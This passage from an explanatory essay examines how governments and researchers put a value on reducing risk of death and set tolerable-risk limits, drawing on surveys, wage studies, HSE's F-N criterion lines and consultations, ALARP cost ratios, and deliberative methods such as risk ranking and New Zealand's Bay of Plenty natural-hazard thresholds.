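Hardly anyone ever has to name a price for a small cut in their risk of death. In a discrete choice experiment, people only have to choose between options, as they do when shopping. Each respondent might see several pairs of cars that differ in price, risk and comfort, and pick one car from each pair. The analyst assumes that people choose the option with the higher score, apart from some random variation, where

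score = −*a* × cost − *b* × risk + other features

and finds the values of *a* and *b* that best predict the choices. The value of a statistical life is *b* ÷ *a*. If an extra £1 lowers the score by 0.02, and an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death lowers it by 0.4, then people treat that chance as equivalent to £20, which again implies £2 million. The respondents still have to make sense of very small probabilities, however, and someone who always picks the safest car shows only that their price is above some minimum.

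A standard gamble uses larger probabilities and leaves money out. Respondents imagine they have an injury and can take a treatment that will either cure or kill them. The researcher looks for the chance of death at which they can't decide between taking the treatment and living with the injury. If someone would accept up to a 2% chance of death to get rid of an injury, the injury is 2% as bad as death to them.

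The department compared standard gambles with contingent valuation in a 1991 study of road injuries. The 414 people who stated payments gave answers implying that preventing six injuries with slight to moderate pain and full recovery within months was worth more than preventing one death. Jones-Lee and Spackman call this "simply not credible". Among the 409 people who answered the gambles, the same injury was on average 2% as bad as death, so about 50 such injuries would equal one death. But the gambles also had a problem, because 75% of respondents would not accept any added risk of death to be cured of a similar injury with a slower recovery.

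### The chained method

Researchers still needed a way to convert a gamble into a sum of money. In *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998) first tried to improve direct questions about payment by holding group discussions before the interviews and letting people revise their answers. The answers still depended on the order of the questions and barely changed with the size of the benefit. In the second part of that work, Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998) split the trade-off between money and death into steps people might find easier to think about. They interviewed 167 people in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor.

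Respondents first considered an injury described on a card: two weeks in hospital with slight to moderate pain, followed by a gradual return to normal health after 18 months. They said how much they would pay for a complete cure and how much compensation they would need to put up with the injury. On average, they would pay £5,258 and would need £33,746 in compensation. Under standard assumptions about how people value money, the rate at which someone would trade money against a small risk of the injury lies between those two sums. For a person who gave the average answers, it is about £10,500.

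Respondents then compared the injury with death. They imagined an accident that would kill them unless they had one of two treatments. Treatment A had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them and otherwise left them with the injury on the card. Treatment B had a higher chance of killing them, *p*, but otherwise restored them to health within days. They sorted cards showing different values of *p* until they found a value at which they had no preference between the treatments. Since both treatments could kill them, nobody could opt for complete safety, as so many people had done in 1991.

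When someone has no preference between the treatments, the expected harm is equal. If *D* is the harm of death and *I* the harm of the injury,

*p* × *D* = 0.001 × *D* + 0.999 × *I*, so *D* ÷ *I* = 0.999 ÷ (*p* − 0.001).

The average *p* was 0.041, which makes death about 25 times as bad as the injury. Multiplying 25 by £10,500 gives roughly £263,000.

That is the value for an imaginary person who gave the average answer to every question. The researchers also calculated a value for each real person, and the average of these was between £2.7 million and £3.0 million, depending on which of two formulas they used for the value of money. A few people who would accept hardly any extra risk had very high values, one above £235 million. Leaving out two respondents cut the average to between £1.0 million and £1.3 million, and the medians were below £500,000. These averages also exclude 16 people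 who would accept no extra risk, whose answers, taken literally, would imply an infinite value.

The researchers checked their method by adding another step to the chain, through a milder injury. If people's answers had been consistent, both chains would have produced about the same value of a statistical life, but the longer chain's averages were about eight times as high. After the researchers removed 15 extreme answers, those averages were still 60 to 70% higher than the simpler chain's. They told the department that anything from £750,000 to £1.25 million was compatible with the findings, and the department took the midpoint of £1 million. The 167 interviews support a value in that region, but the choice of £1 million depended heavily on how the researchers treated a few people's answers.

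### Reading the price from wages

Economists can also estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers earn for dangerous jobs. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays £200 a year more. A worker who takes the more dangerous job accepts £200 for that risk, which implies a value of £2 million. Since no two jobs are that similar, analysts compare the pay of many workers and try to remove the effects of other factors, such as education, experience and industry. They count only the extra pay for danger, which avoids Starr's mistake of treating a miner's whole wage as payment for risk.

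Wage studies measure the extra pay that workers actually receive for facing real danger, but British officials decided in 1980 not to use them. Jones-Lee and Spackman give several reasons. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and unions as well as markets may determine pay. It is hard to separate pay for danger from pay for everything else about a job. The studies also provide no information about people who have safe jobs or no paid job, and there is no strong reason to expect a price from the workplace to apply to travel. There is even less reason to expect it to apply to a disaster that might kill people of every age and occupation.

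### The British and American prices

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department calculates this by adjusting its 2012 value of $9.1 million for changes in prices and real incomes. As it explained in *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), it took the 2012 value from published research. That research compared wages with deaths at work, so the US value is based on behaviour rather than surveys.

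The British value comes almost entirely from surveys. In *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020) trace it to the 1997 interviews and give it as £1 million in 1997 prices, or £1.6 million in 2010 prices. The Department for Transport raises it in line with inflation and income per head, and publishes the current value in its *TAG data book* (2018), which it updates regularly. The sample was 167 people in four places, which Chilton and colleagues call very small, so HM Treasury is generous in describing the value as an average from representative samples of the population. Chilton and colleagues recommend a new survey using the chained method, though they acknowledge a concern that chaining magnifies the effect of people's uncertain answers. In its *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026), the Department for Transport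 agrees that the values need updating and plans to commission new research.

Halving the risk at the plant described above would be worth $71,000 a year at the American price and £8,000 a year, in 2010 money, at the British one. Even after adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, the American price is several times higher. Americans are richer on average and the two governments used different methods, so the gap doesn't only reflect how strongly each public wants to avoid the risk of death.

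### Answers that cost nothing

Critics of these surveys object that respondents never have to pay. Someone may name a generous sum to please the interviewer or to support a good cause. In experiments with real payments, people often pay less than they say they would, a gap known as hypothetical bias.

Researchers have tried to help people answer more carefully. In the 1991 study, people ticked the sums they would definitely pay, crossed out those they definitely would not, and starred the sum they found hardest to decide on, which gave the researchers a range as well as a best estimate. Face-to-face interviewers could also explain the questions and judge whether people had understood them. After a pilot study in 1980, the researchers thought the answers generally reflected people's real preferences, with the possible exception of a question about a local road improvement that would protect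 everybody in the area. That exception matters for catastrophes because cutting the chance of a large accident also protects everybody nearby, whether or not they contribute.

Defenders can also point out that the British price, which comes from surveys, is much lower than the American price, which comes from wages, although exaggerated survey answers should have made it higher. This is weak evidence because the two countries differ in other ways. Still, exaggeration looks like a smaller problem than inconsistency in the British data, where the answers of two people out of 167 more than doubled the average.

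### Who can afford to pay

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. If residents of a rich town would pay £40 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and residents of a poor town would pay £10, the implied values of preventing one death are £4 million and £1 million. A safety measure that costs £2 million per death prevented would be judged worthwhile in the rich town but not in the poor one, although the residents of the poor town may be just as keen to stay alive.

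Governments can avoid this by using a single national average. That works well when general taxation pays for the measure, but if the poor town has to pay through higher fares, its residents are buying safety at a price they would have refused. Another remedy is to give more weight to benefits and costs that fall on poorer people, on the grounds that an extra pound is worth more to them. The Department for Transport has researched such weights and plans to use the results in new guidance. A national average also leaves differences between countries in place. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, offer interim values for the World Health Organization and say that analysts must separately examine who gains and who pays, because the values depend on income.

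Asking people what they would pay also assumes that they have to buy their safety. A household that believes a company has no right to endanger it might reasonably ask for compensation instead, and its income does not limit how much it can ask for. In the 1997 interviews, the average compensation people wanted for the injury was about six times what they would pay to be cured of it. In standard theory the two amounts are nearly equal for very small changes in risk, and Carthy and colleagues relied on this to derive a single price from the two answers. If the gap persists for small risks, the price depends on whether the public is entitled to safety or has to pay for it, which a survey of willingness to pay cannot determine.

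## Limits drafted by regulators and put to public consultation

A survey of willingness to pay doesn't settle whether people are entitled to safety. A limit on risk gives everyone near a plant the same protection, whatever they would have paid. Regulators usually draft such limits, publish them with their reasons and invite comments. Few people could say unprompted how often a chemical plant should be allowed to have an accident that kills 50 of their neighbours, but many could judge a proposed figure once somebody had explained where it came from and what it would change.

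In HSE's 2007 press release *Views sought on societal risk*, deputy chief executive Justin McCracken said that "it is for society as a whole to decide" how much risk around industrial sites is acceptable. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, which is meant for engineers, society has delegated much of that decision. Elected representatives in Parliament define the public's attitude to major hazards, with support from experts and in consultation with the people who may benefit or be harmed.

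Consultation can inform a decision about risk. When HSE published draft rules on lead in the 1990s, the responses confirmed that people still objected to under-18s working in lead smelting and battery manufacture, and the final rules banned such work. A limit on large accidents is harder to comment on than whether teenagers should do a certain job, because the limit consists of a range of frequencies.

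### From a list of accidents to a curve

Regulators usually state such limits on the same graph as an F-N curve, which an analyst can draw from a list of possible accidents. Suppose a plant could have four:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Times per million years | Accidents with at least N deaths per million years (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 2 | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Fire | 10 | 200 | 260 |
| Explosion | 50 | 50 | 60 |
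| Toxic cloud | 200 | 10 | 10 |

The analyst starts with the worst accident and adds the frequencies from the bottom of the table upwards. Only the toxic cloud kills 200 people, so F is 10 at 200 deaths. The explosion and the cloud both kill at least 50, so F is 60 at 50 deaths. On a graph, the result is a staircase that descends from left to right. Both axes are logarithmic because otherwise the rare, large accidents would be invisible against the common, small ones.

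Adding up the heights of the curve at N = 1, N = 2 and so on also gives the plant's expected deaths per year. An accident that kills 50 people adds its frequency to each of the first 50 heights, so the sum includes that frequency multiplied by 50. The total for this plant is 0.0085 deaths a year. The curve also shows how that total divides between small and large accidents.

### The height and slope of a criterion line

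A criterion line sets a maximum for F at every N. It usually has the form

F(N) = C ÷ N^*a*

which is a straight line with a slope of −*a* on logarithmic axes. The regulator has to choose two numbers. *C* sets the height of the line, and regulators tend to fix it with an anchor point, which is one combination of deaths and frequency that they consider just tolerable. The exponent *a* determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

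HSE published the British anchor, 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, without specifying a slope. It later assumed a slope of −1 in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for inspectors applying the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). With that slope, *C* is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01.

The Dutch line for industrial sites is usually given as 0.001 ÷ N² a year, where N is the number of deaths and is at least ten. Its anchor is therefore 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year, and its slope is −2. Dutch authorities traditionally treated the line as a guide value, which they could exceed if they justified the decision.

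| Deaths (N) | The plant's F | British maximum | Dutch maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,260 | 5,000 | none |
| 10 | 260 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 50 | 0.025 |

All frequencies in the table are per million years. The plant's frequencies are below the British line at every death toll, but they exceed the Dutch line by a factor of 26 at 10 deaths and 400 at 200 deaths. At 200 deaths, the Dutch line is 2,000 times as strict as the British one.

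Much of that difference comes from the slope, as hazards A (one death every year) and B (10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years) show. HSE meant the British line only for major industrial sites, but if it were extended to cover both hazards, each would exceed it by a factor of 100, because they have the same expected deaths and a slope of −1 treats such hazards alike. On an extended Dutch line, hazard A would exceed the maximum by a factor of 1,000 and hazard B by a factor of ten million. Choosing a slope therefore means judging how much worse it is for people to die together, and evidence is needed to show whether the public shares that judgement.

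### Who chose the British numbers

The British anchor came from ministers' judgement of Canvey Island. HSE reports that an official advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed it for the transport of hazardous goods. The limits on individual risk came partly from accident statistics and partly from international agreements. HSE's risk policy unit confirmed that the slope was an assumption.

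Layfield had wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, but officials mostly consulted the public after they had settled the numbers. HSE issued *Reducing risks, protecting people* as a discussion document in May 1999 and received over 150 responses, many of them on behalf of several parties. Most were favourable, and nobody identified an area in which the proposed criteria would cause difficulties. HSE then clarified the status of the document and put more emphasis on risk assessment, but its account of the changes does not mention any to the limits.

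HSE could fairly take this as a sign that the people who follow its work had no strong objection, but it's weak evidence that the wider public would have chosen the same limits. By 1999 HSE had been publishing its approach for eleven years, and it observed that the individual limits "rarely bite", since most British industries keep risks well below them. That gave few firms a reason to oppose the limits and few members of the public a reason to notice them.

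### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brought in outsiders at an earlier stage. In 1981, two years after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, it held two workshops on how safe nuclear power stations should be. The first, in Palo Alto, California, dealt with general issues, and the second, in Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, dealt with a paper that proposed specific goals. The participants came from industry, universities, public-interest groups and elsewhere. They held a range of opinions but were not a sample of ordinary residents. The NRC published a draft for comment in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted its final policy statement in 1986.

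Under that policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of fatal cancer. If about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first goal limits the added risk to 5 in 10 million a year.

Both goals limit the risk to an average person nearby, so they do not become stricter for larger accidents. Hazards A and B each give a million people a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which would be twice the first goal's limit. The goals also compare a new risk with those that people already face, as Starr did when he used disease as a yardstick. But the commissioners openly chose 0.1% as a policy, whereas Starr thought he had found his yardstick in the public's behaviour.

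### The 2007 consultation on societal risk

Britain's most direct attempt to consult people about societal risk followed from a gap in the planning system. When a developer wants to build near a hazardous site, the council asks HSE for advice. O'Donnell (2009) explains in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* that HSE considered the people who would use the new building but not the number already living nearby. A town could therefore grow towards a chemical works one estate at a time, each passing the test, while the number of people one accident could kill kept rising.

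HSE had also estimated the societal risk near about 1,400 sites, using the safety reports that COMAH requires of operators. These initial estimates suggested that the risk at about 50 sites exceeded the British anchor and was therefore intolerable by HSE's own criterion.

On 2 April 2007, HSE published a consultation paper known as CD212 on behalf of a group of government departments. It sent printed copies to the main interested parties and about 6,000 notices by email. Almost 5,000 people downloaded the paper before the consultation closed on 2 July. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, a summary of the results, counts 94 responses and classifies 93 of them:

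| Respondents | Number |
|---|---|
| Local authorities | 18 |
| Employers | 17 |
| Industry associations | 12 |
| Members of the public | 8 |
| Trade unions | 5 |
| Charities | 1 |
| Others | 32 |

The paper had twelve questions, and eight of them could be answered yes or no.

| Question | Answers | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should societal risk be used in controlling major hazard sites? | 76 | 97% |
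| Should operators consider it when choosing safety measures? | 77 | 91% |
| Should somebody share the cost of measures that let a new development go ahead? | 68 | 60% |
| Should planning authorities take it into account? | 77 | 96% |
| Should they consult HSE while preparing development plans? | 74 | 96% |
| Should HSE advise on it for individual developments? | 74 | 89% |
| Should it count for some large developments outside the existing zones? | 73 | 85% |
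| Should HSE present this advice differently from its present advice? | 66 | 60% |

The answers on costs are hard to interpret because many respondents said who ought to pay rather than whether anyone should share the cost. Most thought that whoever increased the risk should pay, meaning the operator for a change to the plant and the developer for new houses.

The opening question, which came closest to asking about tolerance, asked what factors should determine when societal risk "might be unacceptable". A third of respondents wanted a robust and transparent method of calculation. About a quarter (24%) mentioned the economic and social benefits of the sites and of development around them, and 23% mentioned the number of people who could be harmed. The site's safety record should count, according to 16%, although 2% disagreed.

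Respondents were not asked whether 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year was the right limit, or to choose between that and a stricter one. A few, mainly from industry, nevertheless wanted everyone involved to agree on what "acceptable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk might be, and others asked for greater clarity about the acceptable level.

So CD212 shows that the organisations involved broadly supported taking societal risk into account. It provides very little evidence of how much societal risk the public would tolerate, and eight members of the public would have been too few to establish this anyway. It also does not properly test the regulators' position that people can judge a number that officials have drafted, because HSE did not ask respondents to judge one.

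### Eleven years without a decision

HSE published its conclusions in January 2008 and passed the difficult questions to a technical advisory group, which HSE's *Societal Risk* describes as a small number of experts from universities, industry and government. Respondents had asked, for example, whether calculations should give extra weight to large accidents. According to O'Donnell, the project decided on balance, after reviews of the evidence, to leave this weighting out of the numerical estimates. A separate group of local planners commented on trials around seven hazardous sites. HSE planned to introduce the new system in 2010 or 2011, if other departments agreed.

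Mullins, Doyle and Taylor (2018), in *The role of Individual and Societal Risk in the ALARP demonstration*, reported that the government had still not decided in favour of it. HSE also made little use of its existing criterion. In guidance for inspectors that it has since withdrawn, HSE said its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It encouraged operators to adopt the cheaper safety measures voluntarily. A site could therefore exceed the frequency that HSE had called intolerable without facing enforcement for that reason alone.

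The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London in December 2005 gave the subject some urgency. The independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which spent several years on the inquiry, concluded in *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008) that the limits of acceptable societal risk "need to come to public debate" and that the public needed to reach a consensus. Yet when the board recommended whom HSE should bring together to agree on those limits, it listed planning authorities, developers, operators, regulators and risk specialists, but not the people who live near the sites.

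### Two failures that make a pass

Even if the public agreed on a criterion line, it might not like the decisions that followed. In *What is wrong with FN-criterion lines for judging tolerability of risk?* (*Risk Analysis*, 1997), Evans and Verlander objected that a regulator who uses such lines can make inconsistent decisions.

Suppose a company can make a chemical by process X or process Y. With X, an accident that kills 10 people happens 1,500 times per million years. With Y, an accident that kills 100 people happens 150 times per million years. The British line allows 1,000 and 100 respectively, so both processes exceed it. The company proposes to use each process for half of every year, which halves both frequencies.

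| | Accidents with at least 10 deaths | Accidents with at least 100 deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British maximum | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Process X | 1,500 | 0 | fails |
| Process Y | 150 | 150 | fails |
| Half a year of each | 825 | 75 | passes |

All three plans have the same expected deaths, 0.015 a year. The regulator would prohibit both processes but allow the company to alternate between them.

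Changing the weight given to large accidents would not fix this. Suppose the regulator gave every accident a harm score *u*(N), which could rise as steeply with the number of deaths as it liked, and judged each plan by the sum of its frequencies times those scores. The plan to alternate would then score exactly halfway between X and Y:

score of the mixture = ½ × score of X + ½ × score of Y

If X and Y both had harm scores above the limit, the mixture's score would be too, because it is their average. But under the criterion line, X and Y fail and the mixture passes, so no set of harm scores can reproduce the line's results. The line's result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. A site whose curve runs just below the British line up to 1,000 deaths passes with about 0.075 expected deaths a year, while a site with a single possible accident, which would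 kill 50 people and has a 1 in 4,500 chance of happening each year, fails with about 0.011.

O'Donnell acknowledges the concern that F-N curves are poor tools for decisions because they don't add up harm in this way. He cites a 1998 paper by Hirst that considered it, but still lists no significant disadvantages of the curves. In its project, HSE treated the lines as guides. It would use the position of a site's curve to help form its initial advice, and analysts could then see which accidents contributed most to the risk. HSE had already called the method "a helpful tool if used sensibly", in the absence of much else.

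This defence of F-N curves is reasonable for an analyst who looks at the whole curve and would notice something odd about processes X and Y. HSE also moved closer to the critics' position when it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths when judging whether an operator had done enough. But if a line is only a guide, consulting the public about it achieves less. People could agree to a limit of 1 in 5,000 without knowing what would happen to a site that exceeded it.

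### How ALARP works below the line

A site whose risk is below the limit must still reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Mullins and colleagues apply this requirement to a 1961 pipeline that carries liquefied petroleum gas past a school, a pre-school centre and a planned childcare centre. They assume that about 1,530 people are near that stretch during the day and 1,050 at night, and the main danger they consider is that somebody digging will hit the pipe.

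The F-N curve for this stretch lay in the middle region, where the operator must consider further measures. One option, laying concrete slabs and marker tape above the pipe, would cost £200,000. It would cut the frequency of such accidents to an eighth and prevent 0.0024 expected deaths a year. Over the remaining life of the pipeline, the cost was 4.15 times the value of preventing those deaths. Adding remotely controlled valves to limit the size of a fire would cost another £150,000 and prevent only about 0.0007 further expected deaths a year, so the additional cost was 11.5 times the value of the additional deaths prevented.

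The engineers allowed costs of up to ten times the benefits because of the level of risk and the children nearby. Under that limit, the operator should install the slabs but could leave out the valves. If the maximum ratio had been 3, the operator could have left out the slabs too on these figures, although a calculation from individual risk put the slabs' cost-to-benefit ratio at only 1.92.

The public had even less influence on this multiplier than on the limits. HSE told its inspectors that an upper value of 10 "has been suggested", and that it was still unclear how the multiplier should change with the level of risk. The line left both options open, and the choice between them depended on the multiplier.

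### The criteria in 2025 and 2026

British chemical sites still use the HSE criteria. In *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, Neilson and Nicholls (2025) set out the sequence that a joint group of regulators and industry agreed. The operator combines all its accident scenarios into one F-N curve, tests it against the HSE criteria, and compares the costs and benefits of further measures only after the site has passed. Neilson, who works for HSE, and Nicholls, a consultant, also warn that companies often mistake *Reducing risks, protecting people* for guidance to industry, when HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions. The joint group planned to publish its own guideline in the first half of 2026.

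In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with what it calls a graded approach. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency considered relying entirely on fixed limits and treating any dose below them as safe, but rejected the idea because the science did not support such a limit for cancer. The public had until 31 August to comment. The proposal covers radiation protection in general, while a separate policy sets the safety goals for reactor accidents.

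The tolerability of risk is central to the decisions of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Many people in the sector told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the prime minister had appointed to review the system, that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages excessive caution. In its final report, the taskforce proposed abolishing the test of gross disproportion, which a judge had earlier called an unjustified gloss on the wording of the law. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the proposal that the legal test should be "what is proportionate", with the level of risk considered from several angles. Under this test, the owner of a pipeline like the one above might argue that slabs costing four times their benefit were no longer necessary.

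Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, including the national standard of tolerable risk. However, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 by the end of September.

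One of the strictest British criteria limits population density and does not mention deaths or probabilities. A developer must show that a site meets it before the government approves the site for a reactor. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) explains that ONR divides the area within 30 kilometres into rings and twelve slices, and gives more weight to people who live closer to the reactor. The weighted population must stay below the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre overall and 5,000 in any slice. The government kept this test in the planning policy that took effect in December 2025. The test is pass or fail, unlike the policy's other factors, and represents ONR's own view of what risk to the public is acceptable.

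ONR has also invited operators, industry bodies and the public to comment on a revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge whether a nuclear site is safe. nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) reproduces the invitation. The consultation ran for eight weeks, until 18 September, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December. Wangmo reports that some of the government's clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Respondents therefore probably had to comment before the government had said how much risk it intends to tolerate.

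## Letting people deliberate before they judge

A consultation collects the opinions people hold when they receive the draft. Supporters of deliberation doubt that most people have an opinion about a danger they have never had to think about. If the supporters are right, a researcher who asks for an immediate answer will get a guess and may mistake it for a settled value. It would then be better to give people information and let them question experts and argue with each other before asking for their judgment.

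An economist running a survey tries to measure preferences without influencing them, whereas the organiser of a deliberative exercise expects people to change their minds and wants them to have good reasons for doing so.

### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in his 1988 book *The Economy of the Earth* that what people want as consumers can conflict with what they judge to be right as citizens. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to visit the valley as it was, yet nearly all of them thought Disney should not build the resort. A survey of willingness to pay would have picked up their wish to ski but missed their view of what the country ought to do with the valley. Others can dispute that view with reasons, unlike a taste for skiing.

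The same conflict can arise over a dangerous plant. A resident might pay only £20 a year to make it slightly safer, because money is tight, and still believe that no company should expose a town to such a danger. Economists can fairly reply that citizens who ignore costs will demand more safety than they would want to pay for. Supporters of deliberation usually answer that the evidence should include the costs.

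*What are shared and social values of ecosystems?* (Jasper Kenter and colleagues, 2015) adds an account of how such judgments form. People hold broad principles, such as fairness or duty to later generations, but have to work out what these imply for a particular case. They did this long ago for familiar choices but may not have started for an unfamiliar catastrophe. Discussion is one way to do it.

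### Sums, recommendations and rankings

In deliberative monetary valuation, a group discusses a proposal and then puts a sum of money on it. The meaning of that sum depends on what the organiser asks. Suppose 20 people from a town of 10,000 households discuss safety equipment for a local plant. If they say what their own households would pay, and the average is £20, the town's total is £200,000. If the organiser instead asks the group what the town should spend, it may settle on £500,000. The members may think the plant's owner should pay, or that richer households should contribute more, so the £500,000 is not a better estimate of what households would pay. The economist Clive Spash made this kind of distinction in a 2007 review, and doubted that a sum negotiated by a group belonged in a cost-benefit analysis.

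In a citizens' jury, typically a dozen or more people, chosen to reflect the wider population, hear witnesses over several days and write a report with recommendations and the reasons for them. They may recommend a numerical limit if the organiser asks for one, but often they recommend a course of action instead, which leaves a regulator without a figure to apply to the next plant.

In structured ranking, people put a list of risks in order of concern. They don't have to name a price or a maximum probability, which makes the task easier but the result less useful for setting a limit.

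### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that most earlier rankings described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. In their method, which they developed largely at Carnegie Mellon University, experts define the risks, choose the characteristics that matter and describe every risk on a summary sheet with the same layout. Participants then decide which risks are worse.

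To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 risks to its pupils, including bus accidents, lead poisoning, lightning and a plane crashing into the building. A sheet on each risk gave the expected number of deaths and injuries, the uncertainty in those estimates, and the most deaths a single event could cause. It also described how well scientists understood the risk and how far pupils or their parents could control it.

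Each participant first read the sheets and ranked the risks alone, by overall impression. They then said how much weight each characteristic deserved, and a formula used those weights to produce a second ranking. The National Science Foundation (1995), which funded the work, said the two procedures were meant to limit the influence of framing on the result. Participants could compare their two rankings and revise them. The group then discussed the risks and agreed on a joint ranking, after which each member ranked the risks again in private.

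For example, suppose expected deaths and the largest possible accident are each scored from 0 to 100, and a participant gives 70% of the weight to the first and 30% to the second.

| | Expected deaths | Largest accident | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus accidents | 100 | 40 | 82 |
| Plane crash | 5 | 100 | 33.5 |

If she had ranked the plane crash first by overall impression, she would now see that it ranks second under her weights. She could move it down or decide that she cares more about large accidents than she had said. To keep it first, she would have to give the largest accident more than about 61% of the weight. The method therefore makes people notice how strongly they object to many deaths at once, the point on which hazards A and B differ.

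The researchers tried the method on 218 risk managers. The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings, both for individuals and for groups, and participants said they were highly satisfied with their group's decisions. Different groups also produced similar rankings, although people did not always agree about which characteristics mattered most. Agreement was weaker for a set of risks the researchers had picked because people tended to disagree about them.

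These results are encouraging, but risk managers, unlike most of the public, are used to reading tables of expected deaths. Everyone also worked from the same summary sheets. If a sheet had made lead poisoning look worse than it was, both procedures would probably have ranked it too high and still agreed with each other. For many years researchers judged the method only by rankings at different stages of the process. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared it with a nationally representative survey, using risks to homeland security. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether deliberation has changed anything.

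*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the US Department of Homeland Security adopted the approach to set priorities among cross-border threats such as terrorism, drug smuggling and disease. A ranking suits that job, but it doesn't show which risks people would tolerate, because they might tolerate every risk on the list or none of them. To find that limit, an organiser would have to ask participants to draw a line across the list between tolerable and intolerable risks, and then work out what probability the line corresponded to.

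### Natural hazards in the Bay of Plenty

The regional council for New Zealand's Bay of Plenty came closer to asking the public for a limit. The region faces earthquakes, tsunamis, eruptions and floods, and in 2013 the council began to rewrite its policy on building in dangerous places. *I can live with this* (Kilvington and Saunders, 2015) reports that the council held that it could not decide which risks were acceptable, tolerable or intolerable without asking the public. It asked residents and other interested parties between January and May 2014.

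The council invited everyone to its "Living with risk" gatherings rather than choosing participants by lot. A notice in the local newspaper, Bay of Plenty Times' *People can have their say on disaster preparation* (2014), advertised the gatherings, including a two-hour meeting in Tauranga. The sessions were meant to help people understand risk and see what their answers could mean for council policy. In *Gaining public input on natural hazard risk and land-use planning* (2019), Kilvington and Saunders judged that the process was robust and that the council weighed public views alongside technical advice when it chose its thresholds. Kilvington and Saunders had helped write a planning framework that the council used, so they were not entirely detached.

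Bay of Plenty Regional Council did eventually set numerical thresholds. Its policy, in *Appendix L* (2016), classes a risk as High if it gives people in the area an average yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, and as Low only if that chance is no more than 1 in 100,000.

If a flood with a 1% yearly probability would kill 10 of the 500 people in an area, the individual risk is 10 × 0.01 ÷ 500, or 1 in 5,000, and the area is rated High. If it would kill four, the risk is 1 in 12,500, and the area is rated Medium unless another test in the policy rates it higher. For people in care, the limit for Low is ten times stricter, at 1 in a million. The assessor also has to consider the number of deaths, injuries and damaged buildings. An event that kills more than 100 people counts as catastrophic.

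In his *Statement of Evidence of Gerard Matthew Willis* to New Zealand's Environment Court, Willis (2020) explained that the policy requires councils to reduce High risks to Medium, or lower if reasonably practicable, and to ensure that new development ends up at Low risk.

The public's influence on these numbers is much less clear. Brown, Horn and colleagues say in *Natural hazard and climate change risk tolerance conversations* (2025) that the 2014 project informed the policy. However, the *Natural Hazard Risk Tolerance Literature Review* (2023) by Toka Tū Ake EQC, the public body that insures New Zealand homes against disasters, lists only the standard consultation behind the thresholds. It also shows that the Australian Geomechanics Society had already suggested 1 in 10,000 for existing slopes and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, and 1 in 10,000 is also HSE's limit for the British public. The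 residents may have agreed with these figures, but experts could have arrived at them without any meetings. The project is good evidence that a council can discuss tolerable risk with residents and use what it hears, but weak evidence that residents can supply the number.

A regional threshold may also fail to satisfy the people it affects most. At Matatā, on the region's coast, officials judged the danger from debris flows to be High for homes at Awatarariki. The councils proposed plan changes, and a residents' association appealed against them. Willis noted that the assessment used the Australian method, but cited expert advice that the council's own method would give the same result with similar inputs. Even with similar thresholds, officials can respond very differently. Brown and colleagues report that a risk of around 1 in 100,000 a year led to compulsory relocation at Matatā, while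 a similar threshold led only to protective measures at a gondola in Queenstown.

### Asteroids in Phoenix and Boston

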